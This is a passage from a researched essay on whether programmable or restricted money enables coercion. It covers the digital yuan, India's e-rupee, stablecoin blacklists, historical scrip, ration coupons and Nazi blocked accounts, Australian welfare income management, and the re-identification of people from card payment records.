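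The H&M case shows a willingness to retaliate, but the campaign succeeded without the e-CNY, which weakens the claim that the e-CNY makes such retaliation possible. The Chinese state also already has some view of what people buy. The central bank ordered Alipay and WeChat Pay to move customers' balances into accounts under its supervision by 2019, and their payments pass through a clearing house that it set up. The e-CNY would make the state's access faster and more complete, particularly for rules that have to act before a payment goes through.

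Officials deny that the e-CNY is meant for surveillance. Yao Qian, who once led the central bank's digital currency research, said it was a way to counter private payment platforms, not a surveillance tool, according to Forkast's *Digital yuan is not a surveillance tool, says Chinese ex-central bank director*. In 2024 the Communist Party expelled him for alleged corruption. The Human Rights Foundation sees cases like his as a reason to distrust any promise about how officials will use the system.

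No source in this debate names a person, group or company whose payments the authorities blocked through the digital yuan for political reasons. The Human Rights Foundation, which would have strong reason to publicise such a case, writes only about what the currency could do. However, a case could go unreported, because Chinese journalists could hardly investigate it and the person affected might see only a failed payment. The authorities have also had little reason to try, since so few people depend on the currency. The absence of known cases is therefore evidence against the claim that China already blocks payments in this way, but it is weak evidence of what China would do if the digital yuan replaced the payment apps.

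### India's e-rupee

The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, opened its retail pilot of the e-rupee in December 2022. Banks distribute the e-rupee through wallets, but it remains the central bank's debt.

One of its purpose-bound trials concerns tenant farmers. A farmer who rents land usually has no title deed to offer a bank, so the bank can't easily confirm that a loan will go into a crop. In a State Bank of India pilot in parts of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, the farmer receives the loan in e-rupees that can buy only farm supplies such as seed and fertiliser. Shaktikanta Das, then governor of the Reserve Bank, said in August 2024 that the way people used the money could identify them as farmers where land records could not. The restriction may therefore give people credit they would not otherwise get. Das gave no figures on repayment or on how many farmers sold the fertiliser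 for cash, so it is hard to know whether the restriction worked.

The e-rupee as a whole is small. About 6 million people were using it in March 2025, when roughly 10 billion e-rupees ($120 million) were in circulation. In December 2023, Indian banks had raised its use to a million transactions a day by offering incentives and paying some staff benefits in e-rupees. Six months later, there were about 100,000 transactions a day. India's instant payment network, UPI, was then carrying several hundred million payments a day between ordinary bank accounts.

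### How a stablecoin issuer freezes tokens

Private issuers have gone much further in blocking people. A dollar stablecoin is a program, run on a shared ledger, that records each address's balance. On Ethereum, the contract for Tether's USDT, the largest stablecoin, also has a blacklist that only the contract's owner can edit. The contract blocks any transfer from an address on the list. A second function sets a blacklisted address's balance to zero and reduces the total supply by the same amount. Tether can then issue the same number of new tokens to a theft victim or a government. Circle's USDC contract stops a blacklisted address from receiving as well as sending tokens, but has no function for destroying the tokens held there.

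Between 2023 and 2025, Tether froze about $3.3 billion in USDT at more than 7,000 addresses, and Circle froze about $109 million in USDC at 372 addresses, according to the blockchain analysis firm AMLBot. Circle generally waits for a court order or a sanctions listing, while Tether also acts on police requests. Most of the known cases involve theft, fraud or sanctions, and victims have recovered money they would have lost for good in a system without a blacklist.

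Tornado Cash shows that a freeze can come long before any judgment on its legality. The US Treasury sanctioned this program, which mixes users' tokens to hide where they came from, in August 2022. Circle promptly froze about $75,000 in USDC at the listed addresses, while Tether declined to freeze any unless law enforcement asked. In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning the program's unchangeable code, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The two companies had faced the same list and made opposite choices. Premise 4, about needing only a few people, assumes there is no such discretion. Tether gave up much of its discretion in December 2023, when it began freezing addresses on the sanctions list without waiting for a request.

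A stablecoin contract records the sender's address, the amount and the destination, but usually not the holder's name or what the tokens are buying. A holder whose address is frozen can open another in seconds, but can't move the frozen tokens to it. Tether also needs more than one authorised signature to freeze an address, and the first is visible on the public ledger before the last is added. AMLBot estimated in 2025 that people had moved about $78 million before these freezes took effect.

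The GENIUS Act, which the US president signed on 18 July 2025, will require companies that issue payment stablecoins to have the technical ability to seize, freeze or destroy the tokens or block their transfer, and to do so when lawfully ordered. An order must come from a court or an authorised federal agency, identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision, and be open to review or appeal. Foreign issuers will need the same ability if American exchanges are to offer their tokens. The act takes effect on 18 January 2027 or 120 days after the regulators issue their final rules, whichever comes first.

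An agency could send the same order to every regulated issuer, which weakens Dowd's case for competing private money. The act does not require issuers to restrict particular purchases, however, and the conditions on orders make blanket restrictions hard to justify.

For now, few ordinary people would notice. The European Central Bank found that 5% of euro area consumers held stablecoins in August 2025, mainly to trade other crypto assets, according to *Kiffmeister's #Fintech Daily Digest (20261119)* (kiffmeister, 2026). Cong, Liao and colleagues found that smart contracts handled 69% of stablecoin transfer volume on Ethereum in 2025, but mostly in financial trading, according to a summary of their paper in *Kiffmeister's #Fintech Daily Digest (20261124)* (kiffmeister, 2026).

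### Low take-up and the turn to wholesale money

Public indifference to central bank digital currencies is the best evidence against the fear that central banks are about to gain control of daily spending. Nigeria launched its eNaira in October 2021, and IMF staff found a year later that 98.5% of wallets went unused in any given week. The Chinese and Indian figures fit the same pattern, in which people take the free money and go back to their old payment methods.

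Nigeria also shows how this could change. In early 2023 the government withdrew old banknotes faster than it replaced them. The shortage caused riots, and people looked for any other way to pay. By March the central bank reported 13 million eNaira wallets, more than twelve times as many as the previous October, but the eNaira still wasn't a success.

Several central banks have turned to wholesale projects. In November 2026 the Bank of Israel said it would concentrate on money for financial institutions. According to its *Digital Shekel CBDC* page, it aims to run a pilot with real wholesale currency within two years, starting with purchases of its own short-term securities in digital form. It had found possible benefits in a retail digital shekel but concluded that present conditions didn't justify a decision to issue one. NEWSru.co.il's *Банк Израиля пока не будет выпускать "криптошекель"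 для населения* (2026) reported that the governor, Amir Yaron, said this was not the time to decide. The bank has postponed the decision and will keep watching developments. Also in November 2026, Singapore's central bank sold S$100 million of digital bills and settled them in wholesale currency.

This shift makes the argument about retail control less urgent in these countries, because a currency that only banks can hold can't be used to stop anyone from buying a train ticket. But the IMF's November 2026 review of the field also found growing interest in programmable retail currency for targeted public spending. If such a currency is introduced, the first people to rely on it will probably be benefit recipients.

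## Expiring and restricted money before computers

Older systems show what happens when most of a person's money is restricted, which the digital yuan and the e-rupee can't show because few people depend on them. In the twentieth century, an Austrian town paid workers in notes that lost value every month, and American coal companies paid miners in tokens for the company shop. Chinese cities sold grain only to people with local coupons. In Nazi Germany, Jewish account holders needed an official's permission to withdraw their own money. The Austrian notes did hardly any harm, while the German restrictions were part of a campaign of robbery that ended in deportation and murder.

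### Money that decays

Silvio Gesell, a German businessman in Argentina during the severe depression of the 1890s, came to think that money itself was part of the problem. He reasoned that owners of potatoes or iron have to sell before the goods rot or rust, but owners of money can wait, and in a slump they all do. He therefore wanted notes to lose a thousandth of their face value each week, about 5% a year, unless their holders bought stamps and stuck them on. The American economist Irving Fisher campaigned for the idea in the United States, though he called Gesell a "quasi-economist" in *Stamp Scrip* (1933).

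Wörgl, a market town of about 4,300 people in the Austrian Tyrol, tried it in the summer of 1932. About 350 residents were out of work, and residents owed the town 118,000 schillings in back taxes. Mayor Michael Unterguggenberger, a follower of Gesell, persuaded the council to issue notes of 1, 5 and 10 schillings. According to Ottacher's *Der Welt ein Zeichen geben* (2007), whoever held a note at the start of each month had to add a stamp worth 1% of its face value, and a note lost that much value for each missing stamp. Taking part was voluntary, and anyone could exchange the notes for ordinary schillings at the town hall or the local savings bank for a 2% fee.

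The town paid its staff half their wages in notes, and later three-quarters, with their agreement. It paid the men on its relief works entirely in notes. Every trader in town accepted them, and the town took them for local taxes, rent and water. The post office and the railway refused them.

A 10-schilling note needed a new 0.10-schilling stamp each month, so someone who kept it for a year paid 1.20 schillings, or 12% of its face value. Someone who received it on 5 August and spent it on 30 August paid nothing. If the note had expired after 30 days, it would have been worth 10 schillings on the last day and nothing on the next.

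The difference is greatest for savers. A worker who saved one 10-schilling note at the end of each month for a year would have paid 6.60 schillings for stamps on savings of 120, or 2.40 to change each note into schillings straight away. If the notes had instead expired after 30 days and could not be changed, the worker could never have had more than 10 schillings saved.

Shopkeepers enforced the rule by looking at the note, so the town needed little more than a printer and someone to sell stamps. People avoided the charge by spending quickly, and some paid their taxes early. Over the whole experiment, the stamps brought in 679 schillings, or about 0.16 schillings per resident.

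Many people also exchanged their notes. In *A sustainable miracle?*, Jeremy September (2026) reports that a municipal secretary recalled staff taking their pay straight downstairs to the bank. By one contemporary count, people exchanged 34,500 schillings' worth in nine months, about six times the average amount in circulation. Jeremy September infers a total of 66,300 schillings from the 1,326 schillings of income that other sources attribute to the exchange fee. That total may be too high, because the table that Ottacher reprints includes sales of notes to collectors in the 1,326 schillings.

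### The miracle of Wörgl

The usual claim for the notes is that unemployment in Wörgl fell by 25% while it rose by 19% in Austria as a whole. The 25% figure leaves out people who lost their jobs in 1933. Ottacher reports a later correction to between 11% and 16%. If 350 people were out of work at the start, the corrected fall is roughly 40 to 55 people. The town's relief works employed up to 60, so this hiring could explain the whole fall, whatever money the town used to pay the men.

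The town may not have been able to hire them without the notes. It already owed 1.3 million schillings to a bank in Innsbruck, and the mayor was turned down when he asked Fisher's assistant about a loan from Wall Street. But the works also drew on unemployment funds and a credit of 12,000 schillings from the province, so the notes were not the only cause of the hiring. People who owed the town taxes also had an obvious use for the notes, and Alfred Hornung, a critic at the time, thought this was the main thing keeping them in circulation. By the mayor's figures, residents paid off about two-thirds of the unpaid taxes in a year, so this source of demand would soon have run out.

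The evidence is too thin to settle the matter. No researcher followed the experiment while it ran, the town's 1933 accounts did not survive the Second World War, and the Austrian average is a poor comparison for one small town. Supporters also wrote much of what people still quote. Beyond Money's *The End Results of the Wörgl Experiment* reprints a report that says the notes sped up trade far more than anyone might have expected, but its author was defending the scheme.

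The notes ended because the authorities banned them. The central bank had a legal monopoly on issuing money and pressed the government to act, especially after other towns wanted to copy Wörgl. In June 1933 the mayor spoke to 170 other mayors in Vienna. The town ignored the ban for months and withdrew its notes only in September, after the authorities threatened to send in the police. Austria's highest administrative court upheld the ban in November without ruling on whether the notes had done any good.

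### Is expiry oppressive in itself?

Nobody in Wörgl seems to have felt trapped by the town's expiring money, which suggests that expiry is not oppressive in itself. A Swiss politician who questioned residents, from the priest to the cinema owner, found that they all approved. Their only complaint was that the stamps didn't stick well enough. However, he recorded no women's answers, and Hornung saw neither great enthusiasm nor general rejection.

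They had little reason to, because ordinary schillings circulated beside the notes and nobody had to lose more than the fee for changing them. Even the relief workers, who were paid only in notes, could exchange 100 schillings of pay for 98 that the railway would accept. If the town had closed the exchange, those men could not have used their wages to buy a train ticket or post a letter, even if the notes had never lost value.

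American towns that copied the idea in 1933 charged 2% a week, so a year's stamps on a one-dollar note cost $1.04. The Cleveland Fed's *Stamp Scrip* (2008) explains that this covered redeeming the note in full, with a few cents left for running costs. In effect, the people who used the note paid for all of it. Ottacher thinks this rate was far too high and says it reduced the scheme to a way of raising money from residents. Most of these schemes ended within a year.

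Expiry becomes dangerous when people receive all their income in expiring money and can't exchange it for money that doesn't expire. They can buy what they need this month but can't save, and people without savings find it hard to go on strike or leave a bad employer. The employers in the next case used tokens that never expired to gain similar power over workers.

### Wages for one shop

Under the British truck system, employers paid workers in goods, or in tokens redeemable only at the employer's shop. The Truck Act of 1831 required employers in many trades to pay wages in coin and forbade them to dictate where workers spent it. An 1887 act extended the protection to nearly all manual workers.

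American coal companies used the same system well into the twentieth century. *Company Stores*, in the online West Virginia Encyclopedia (e-WV), reports that by 1922 almost 80% of the state's miners lived in company houses and shopped at company stores. Appalachian History's *Company Store Scrip* (2018) explains that the tokens, known as scrip, were in theory an advance on wages a miner had yet to earn. A family that could wait until payday might therefore avoid scrip, but one that ran short had to shop where it was accepted, which was often the only store in town.

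Fishback (1986), in *Did Coal Miners “Owe Their Souls to the Company Store”?*, found that miners generally did not sink ever deeper into debt to the store, contrary to the popular view from the song "Sixteen Tons". Company stores charged similar prices to independent stores nearby, and where an isolated mine's store charged more, higher wages may have made up for it. The National Park Service's *Scrip* says that company stores usually charged more than other retailers, though many customers thought the prices fair once they counted the cost of travelling elsewhere. The two accounts are reasonably consistent, because a store in a remote valley has higher costs as well as fewer competitors.

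Fishback's explanation is that mines had to compete for workers. A company that overcharged at its store was in effect cutting wages, and its miners could go to another mine. That protected them only while other mines were hiring. In a slump, a miner who quarrelled with the company could lose his job, his house and his store credit at once. Scrip mattered less than these, but it made leaving harder because a family paid in tokens had little cash for a move.

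Miners found ways around the restriction. The Stearns Company, in Kentucky, issued $796,000 in scrip in 1939, but only 43.5% of it was spent in the company's own stores. The remaining $450,000, roughly, presumably went to traders who accepted it at a discount or to people who bought it for cash. Mail-order firms such as Sears Roebuck also took business from company stores by delivering to the coalfields by train.

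Laws took longer to have an effect. Some states regulated company stores, but the historian Lou Athey notes that large companies got round these laws by turning their stores into separate corporations, so that on paper the employer no longer owned them. Athey attributes the stores' decline after mid-century to cars, catalogues and chain stores, while Appalachian History also credits changes in state and federal law. Cars let miners shop in other towns, so company stores had to compete with the shops there. Stearns went on issuing scrip until 1964.

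### Grain coupons and the right to live in a city

From the 1950s, city residents in China needed both money and a coupon for the correct weight to buy rice. Other coupons covered fuel and bicycles. According to China Briefing's *China's commodity ration coupons*, the average grain ration was about 15 kilograms a month for a man and 13 for a woman. At that rate, a coupon for ten jin (five kilograms) would have lasted a man about ten days.

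The coupons were valid only in a particular region. A man from Shanxi province with a year's savings and Shanxi coupons could not lawfully buy rice in Shanghai. This restriction tied the ration to household registration (*hukou*), which recorded every citizen as belonging to one place and as either rural or urban. The state supplied grain to city residents, while villagers mostly ate what their collective farm kept from the harvest. Villagers had almost no way to change their status.

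The government formally set up the registration system in 1958 and enforced it strictly from the early 1960s. Hayward, in *Reorganising Chinese Labour*, describes its purpose as harnessing rural labour to feed the cities and build industry. This required villagers to stay in their villages. The coupons helped to keep them there without constant policing, because migrants who entered a city illegally still needed coupons to buy food.

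There were also other controls. Chuang's *Ossification*, from a left-wing journal about China, describes officials checking travel documents at major transport hubs between 1955 and 1957, when citizens still had a legal right to move. It says household registration made a later mass removal of people from the cities possible. Nobody knows how many villagers would have left if the checks had been the only obstacle.

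The coupons also had a legitimate purpose. Grain was scarce, and without rationing the poorest city households would have gone short first. The system gave registered city residents a broadly fair share, but the villagers who grew the grain had no claim to the state's supply. China Briefing's claim that everyone got a fair share leaves them out.

People evaded the rules by trading coupons on the black market, or by carrying food from home and eating with relatives. The system weakened in the 1980s, when markets began to sell grain to anyone who could pay, and the government abolished the last coupons in the first half of the 1990s. Household registration still exists, yet very large numbers of villagers have since moved to the cities to work. This suggests that the coupons had done much to keep people in place, although the break-up of the collective farms in the same period also freed people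 to leave.

### Permission to use one's own money

Germany's blocked accounts began as an ordinary emergency measure. During the 1931 banking crisis, the Weimar government restricted all transfers of money abroad. The Nazi government inherited the rules and tightened them. Banken (2006), in *The Influence of the SS on the Foreign Exchange Controls*, finds that hardly any of the rules singled out Jews before 1935, though they harmed Jews most because so many were trying to emigrate.

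A change to the currency law on 1 December 1936 allowed officials to issue "security orders" blocking the property of people they suspected of planning to emigrate. The money stayed in the owner's name. But the owner needed permission from the regional currency office for every transaction, including rent, taxes and gifts to relatives, according to Susanne Meinl's paper in a collection introduced by the historian Gerald Feldman. Officials later imposed these orders on Jews automatically, whether or not they meant to leave.

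The case of Alexander Fiorino, an elderly retired banker in Kassel, shows how this worked. His care cost more than his income, and in 1939 he decided to sell a house. The notary handling the sale told the currency office, which demanded a list of everything Fiorino owned. Within days it ordered him to pay the proceeds into a blocked account, and it extended the order to his art collection. After he died in 1940, his heirs had to negotiate with the office over the paintings. A museum bought 36 of the works for far less than they were worth.

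To send Reichsmarks abroad legally, emigrants had to pay them into a blocked account at a state-owned bank, which kept a share. That share rose from 20% in 1934 to 68% in June 1935, 81% in October 1936, 90% in June 1938 and 96% in September 1939. Emigrants above a certain level of wealth also had to pay a separate tax of a quarter of their property.

The orders named individuals. Staatsarchiv Leipzig's *Sicherungsanordnungen gegen mehrere Personen, Bd. 24*, the twenty-fourth volume of such orders from that city's currency office, covers more than two dozen people, three of them called Feller. Much of the information each order needed came from outside the currency offices, from banks, customs officers, tax officials and the Gestapo, the secret police. From 1937 the authorities also enlisted the post office, the railway, estate agents and removal firms to watch for Jews preparing to leave.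 Banken describes customs and currency officials, notably in Hamburg, who went further than the law required and froze everything a person owned on a vague suspicion.

Some people smuggled out part of their property. They had gold or silver made into vacuum flasks, hand mirrors and number plates. In the village of Josbach, the Nazi mayor, Heinrich Haupt, had borrowed books from a Jewish family, the Steinfelds, when he was too poor to buy his own. As they prepared to emigrate, he spent the last of their money on diamonds and camera lenses that they could sell abroad. When the customs officer came to inspect their luggage, Haupt sent him away after a brief look. The Steinfelds and their valuables reached the United States.

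Few officials behaved as Haupt did, but the number of cases strained the system. Emigrants stripped of their citizenship also lost their property, and Martin Dean, in the same collection, follows the Berlin tax office that collected it. The office received 93 new cases involving property in 1936 and about 1,300 in 1939. By late 1941 its director doubted that it could handle thousands of cases at once. A decree of 25 November 1941 made the loss of citizenship and property automatic for Jews living abroad, and a secret order soon extended this to Jews the state had deported to the occupied east. Officials no longer had to argue each case, but they still had to find and seize the property, and regional finance offices shared that work.

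### What made restricted money coercive

| | Wörgl notes | Company scrip | Grain coupons | Blocked accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other income | Schillings, for a 2% fee | Some cash on payday | Cash, but it could not lawfully buy rationed grain alone | Very little that officials did not control |
| Issuer's hold on goods or movement | None | Job, house and often the only shop | Grain supply and place of residence | Emigration, and increasingly any chance to earn |
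| Who the rule covered | Everyone who took part | Everyone who drew scrip | Everyone, by place and status | Named people, then all Jews |
| Clerks needed | Very few | Pay and shop clerks | Ration clerks in every city | Staff in several agencies, with a decision for each withdrawal |

Access to other money explains most of the difference between Wörgl and the rest. Of the four, only Wörgl's notes were designed to lose value, but they were also the easiest to avoid. A miner had fewer alternatives, though more than the song suggests. A person whose only money is on a modern welfare card is in some respects closer to the miner than to Wörgl's council staff.

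Scrip and coupons controlled people largely because of the issuer's other powers. The coal company could use scrip to keep families at its store because it had built the town. A Chinese villager's cash could not buy grain in the city because the state controlled the supply. If private traders had been free to sell grain there, the coupon would only have offered a discount. Restricted money was most coercive where the same authority controlled both the money and the things people needed to buy with it, or their freedom to go elsewhere.

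Restrictions on money could help to confine people without targeting individuals. The coupons treated everyone with the same registration alike, and they helped to confine far more people than the blocked accounts did. The German system also let officials decide case by case. An official could let Fiorino pay for his care but refuse him the money from his house, or allow one family's transfer and delay another's. Printed notes cannot do this because the rule on them is the same for every holder.

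Exercising that discretion with paper records took a lot of labor. Wörgl could run its notes with a handful of people because the rule was printed on them and shopkeepers applied it. The currency offices needed staff to read requests and decide on them, and informants to tell them whom to watch. Software can apply a separate rule to each account without a clerk, which makes premise 4, about how few people the system needs, more plausible now than in 1936. But the need for clerks gave German Jews little protection, because enough officials, bankers and notaries were willing to do the work. A man like Haupt could help only the family he was dealing with.

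## What restricted welfare cards did to the people who used them

In 2007 the Australian government began restricting how Aboriginal people on benefits in the Northern Territory could spend half of their payments. It hoped that parents would buy more food and less alcohol, leaving their children better off. Economists later found that babies exposed to the policy before birth weighed less than others, probably because the new system left many families without money they were owed. The restriction itself seems to have had little effect on what people bought.

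### Half of every payment

The policy, known as income management, was the core of the emergency measures that the federal government announced after a report on child sexual abuse in Aboriginal communities. According to *Unintended Consequences of Welfare Reform* (Doyle, Schurer and Silburn, 2020), it covered 73 remote communities and ten town camps, which are Aboriginal settlements in or near towns. To target these communities, the government suspended the part of the Racial Discrimination Act that guarantees equality before the law, so residents could not use it to challenge the policy.

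The payments stayed the same size, and half of each one still went into the person's bank account. Centrelink, the benefits agency, held the other half in a separate account for "priority needs" such as food, rent, bills and clothing, and nobody could withdraw it as cash. The rule applied to pensions and disability payments as well as unemployment benefits. Only 3% of the people it covered ever got an exemption, mostly because they had moved away.

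At first there was no card. People shopped at a licensed community store, which deducted the money from their Centrelink account at the till, or they asked Centrelink for gift cards to use at shops in larger towns. Centrelink could also pay a landlord or an electricity company directly. Before a trip, people had to arrange for a store at their destination to have access to their money. The BasicsCard, a debit card with a PIN, made this easier from September 2008. It worked only at participating stores, so the main control on spending was a list of approved payees.

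### Lighter babies

The government introduced the policy community by community over 13 months, in an order that had no apparent connection with the health of babies there. Doyle and colleagues could therefore compare places where it had started with places still waiting:

```
effect = change in birth weight where the policy had started
         - change in birth weight where it had not started yet
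```

A baby counted as exposed if the policy had reached the mother's community before the last three months of pregnancy. The main sample was 1,083 babies. Births from the year before were added to help separate the policy's effect from the effects of the season, the mother's age and the community.

In the version that Doyle, Schurer and Silburn later published in the *Journal of Health Economics*, exposure to the policy reduced average birth weight by 85 grams. It also raised the risk of low birth weight (under 2,500 grams) by 3 percentage points, an increase of roughly a fifth from the rate of about 14% in these communities before the policy.

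The 2020 version put the fall in birth weight at 95 grams with a standard error of 50, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 190 grams to a very slight gain. Without any adjustments, exposed babies were only 10 grams lighter, so the result depends on the adjustments being right. But Doyle and colleagues tried more than a dozen other methods and samples, and all of them gave a fall of between 60 and 200 grams. When they pretended that the policy had started one, two or three years earlier, they found only small differences that could easily be due to chance. The size of the harm is uncertain, but there is no sign of the improvement the government wanted.

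### Money that people could not reach

Doyle and colleagues looked for other explanations and were left with the payments themselves. The policy had not changed how many women had babies or how healthy those women were. Mothers did not report drinking more, and the increase in reported smoking was too uncertain to mean much. Better medical care had not saved frail babies who would otherwise have died.

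Before people could spend the restricted half of their benefits, they had to meet a Centrelink caseworker and agree on a spending plan. If they missed the meeting, Centrelink still set the money aside, but they could not spend it. By late November 2007 almost a quarter of recipients were in this position, and about half of all the restricted money had no plan. A year into the rollout, a fifth of the restricted money still had no plan.

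After 13 weeks without contact, Centrelink also stopped the other half of the payment, which happened to 1,833 people. Doyle and colleagues assume a typical payment of A$210 a week, so someone who lost access to A$105 of it for 13 weeks would have been A$1,365 short before the payment stopped completely. About a third of the 21,763 people on the scheme missed at least one payment, including people whose payments were suspended for other reasons, such as paperwork errors or a jail term. Centrelink restored most of these payments, but 3,020 were still missing in March 2009.

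This explanation is a reasonable inference, but nobody has linked particular mothers to particular missing payments. The trouble came from the authorisation function's default, which was to refuse every purchase from the restricted half until somebody filed a plan. A mother who never drank could therefore lose the use of her food money for a reason unrelated to the ban on alcohol.

School attendance fits the same explanation. *The Effect of Quarantining Welfare on School Attendance in Indigenous Communities* (Cobb-Clark, Kettlewell and colleagues, 2021) used the policy's staggered start and the daily records of 9,162 pupils at 130 schools. Attendance had averaged 63%. It fell by 3 percentage points in the first five months after the policy reached a community, or about two and a half extra absences per pupil. The drop was largest in the third month. Average attendance then recovered to its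 old level but never rose above it, and the pupils who had attended most regularly were still missing more school than before.

Attendance recovered while the restriction was still in force, which suggests that the disruption of the early months caused the fall. Some children missed school because they had travelled with their parents to a distant Centrelink office to sort out missing money. But attendance had already slipped a little before the policy began, perhaps because families feared that schools would pass their records to Centrelink. Measured from that lower starting point, the estimated fall is about a percentage point smaller.

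### Whether people bought different things

A rule like this can only affect people who were spending more than half of their benefits on things it excludes. Suppose a household receives A$400 and spends A$260 on food and rent. The rule reserves A$200 for such things, so the household can carry on as before. A household that spends only A$150 on them would have to shift A$50 from its other spending, or buy A$50 of extra groceries and sell them for cash.

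Cobb-Clark and colleagues estimate that between 13% and 20% of low-income households in the Territory were in the second position, though their figures include households outside the affected communities. If that is about right, the government put whole communities through the procedure to change the habits of perhaps one household in six. Some of those households found ways around it, and researchers heard of people trading their cards or groceries for cash.

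There is little sales data. At ten community stores, people spent no more on food after the policy began. People appeared to gamble less at one venue in each of two towns, but they could have been gambling somewhere else.

The official evaluations were much more favourable. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency, concluded in 2010 that people were spending more on essentials, and the department in charge reported that many people, especially women, had come to see the policy as helpful. Some Aboriginal people said they ate better, saved more and faced fewer demands for money from relatives, a practice known as humbugging. That last benefit deserves to be taken seriously, because it is easier for people to refuse a relative when they cannot withdraw the cash.

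The evaluators' evidence is weak because they relied on small groups of residents and staff who were not chosen at random, and nobody had collected comparable information before the policy started. Cobb-Clark and colleagues found the opposite on humbugging, which rose by 29 percentage points in their survey data, but this evidence is also weak because only 30 families in the survey had gone onto income management.

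Doyle and colleagues cite research showing that birth weights rose when the United States introduced food stamps, which also restrict what people can buy. But food stamps gave families extra resources, whereas the Australian policy put conditions on money people already had. Doyle and colleagues also describe a survey of ten studies that compared gifts of food or food vouchers with gifts of cash in poorer countries. Most found no significant difference, which suggests that the extra resources help more than the restrictions do.

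The recent state bans on buying soda with food benefits changed what people bought, but they are much narrower than income management. A shopper who can't use the benefit for soda can still use it for everything else in the basket.

### The Cashless Debit Card

In 2016 the government began testing a stricter card in two remote areas, Ceduna in South Australia and the East Kimberley in Western Australia. The Cashless Debit Card restricted up to 80% of a person's benefits. It blocked alcohol, gambling and cash withdrawals but allowed most other purchases. Local leaders supported the trial and helped design it. More than three-quarters of the participants were Indigenous, compared with about 30% of the population in those areas.

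In 2018 the Australian National Audit Office concluded that the Department of Social Services had consulted people properly about the trial and dealt with operational problems as they arose. But the department had monitored the results so poorly that it was hard to tell whether harm from drinking, gambling and drug use had fallen. It had not collected an adequate baseline and had ignored some of the administrative data it could have used. In *Improvements to Cashless Debit Card trial*, the minister responsible, Dan Tehan, said the auditors had confirmed that the trials were on track. That was fair about the administration, but it didn't address whether the trials had reduced harm.

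The government extended the card to more regions anyway. The Australian National Audit Office's follow-up audit, *Implementation and Performance of the Cashless Debit Card Trial* (2022), found that the department still had not shown that the card was achieving its aims. A second evaluation had arrived 18 months late, with similar weaknesses to the first. The law required an independent expert to review it, but no one did. The department still refused to commission a review, saying that it would only repeat the known problems with the data. Yet it had relied on the same evaluation to report publicly that the card was reducing social harm.

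The costs are relevant to premise 4, that only a few people are needed to run such a system. By one official estimate, income management cost about A$9,000 per participant per year, on top of the benefit itself. The Cashless Debit Card cost A$36.5 million in 2020–21 and had 16,685 participants in February 2022, or roughly A$2,200 each if the number of participants was similar in both years. The government had wanted a cheaper way to restrict welfare money, and an ordinary debit card seems to have been one, though the two estimates may not cover the same expenses.

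### Abolition and return

Before the 2022 election, the Labor Party promised to scrap the Cashless Debit Card and make the BasicsCard voluntary, as RMIT's *Promise check* records. It kept the first promise when Parliament passed a law that September to abolish the Cashless Debit Card, and the last participants left the program by 6 March 2023, according to the Department of Social Services' *Changes to income management legislation*.

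For many cardholders, mostly the name changed. Participants in the Northern Territory and parts of northern Queensland had to move to a new scheme, enhanced income management, while those in the other trial areas could leave. People on the new scheme have a Visa debit card called the SmartCard, and everyone who now enters income management gets one.

In July 2026 about 33,000 people were on either kind of income management, 94% of them in the Northern Territory. These figures come from *Labor promised to end compulsory income management in 2022* (Markham and Klein, 2026), by two academics who oppose the policy. The schemes restrict how people can spend between 50% and 70% of a payment, and 82% of the people on them are Indigenous. Fewer than one in ten volunteered. Those who did presumably find the card useful, and a voluntary scheme would let them keep it.

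In June 2026 the government removed the expiry dates from the rules behind compulsory income management. The Greens tried to restore them in September, but Labor and the opposition Coalition voted the motion down. Parliament may not have to look at the matter again until 2033. In 2024, Parliament's human rights committee had recommended making the scheme voluntary. It found a "considerable risk" that compulsion unlawfully limited people's rights to social security, privacy and equality. Markham and Klein take this to mean that the policy does breach human rights, which is a stronger claim than the committee made.

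### People with few votes

Indigenous people make up about 3% of Australia's population, and governments of both main parties have kept these restrictions for 19 years despite weak evidence that they work. It seems unlikely that either party would put half of every retired voter's pension on such a card. Other countries have also first imposed such restrictions on people with little influence over elections.

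None of these cases involved a government using cards against its opponents, so they are limited evidence about political coercion. The Australian rules mostly depended on where people lived and which benefit they received, and participants could still give the unrestricted half of their money to any party they liked. Hungry families and missed payments were failures of Australian policy, but they might serve the aims of a government that wanted to frighten its critics. New Zealand has moved a little closer to using restriction as a threat. Inside Government quotes a minister saying that people who do not meet their benefit obligations may have half of their main benefit put on a card for four weeks, and that the card works only at approved shops.

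Germany changed its law in 2024 to let authorities pay asylum seekers by card. Most states limited cash to €50 a month for each adult. Supporters wanted to stop asylum seekers from sending benefits abroad and hoped fewer would come. That July, a social court in Hamburg ruled that a fixed limit took no account of individual needs and ordered the city to let one family, with a toddler and a pregnant mother, have more of its benefits in cash. The ruling was interim and applied only to that family.

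Volunteers got round the limit on cash withdrawals faster than the courts could act. An asylum seeker buys a supermarket voucher with the card, and a volunteer buys the voucher for its full value in cash and uses it for their own groceries. The state can't easily stop this exchange, even though it can block cash withdrawals.

Britain pays asylum seekers through a prepaid card called Aspen. When the Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, moved the card to a new company in May 2021, some people went days or weeks without a working card, much as Australian families had lost access to their money in 2007. The card also records where people shop. The Home Office has used those records to check whether asylum seekers were living where it had housed them, and has stopped payments to some who appeared to be living elsewhere.

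## How AI turns payment records into decisions about people

When the Home Office used Aspen card records to check where asylum seekers were living, it already knew who they were and which address to check the records against. Premise 2 is more demanding because it requires AI to choose the targets from a whole population. That is easy if the targets are people who made a particular payment, such as a donation to a certain charity, but much harder if software has to infer from ordinary purchases what someone believes or plans to do. Because targets of this second kind are usually rare, even a very accurate detector would flag far more innocent people than real targets.

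### Four purchases

Removing names from payment records does little to hide the people in them, as de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues showed in *Unique in the shopping mall* (2015). They studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people at 10,000 shops in one country. Each entry gave the shop, the day and the price, with a code in place of the customer's name.

Suppose someone knows that Scott went to a particular bakery on 23 September and a particular restaurant on 24 September. If only one customer code in the data has both purchases, it must be Scott's, and anyone with the data can look up the rest of his shopping. De Montjoye and colleagues ran this test with purchases picked at random. Four were enough to single out 90% of the customers, and knowing roughly what each purchase cost raised the risk of being singled out by 22% on average. They then made the data less precise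 by grouping shops into clusters of 350 and dates into 15-day periods. Four purchases with rough prices then singled out fewer than 15% of people, but ten still singled out more than 80%.

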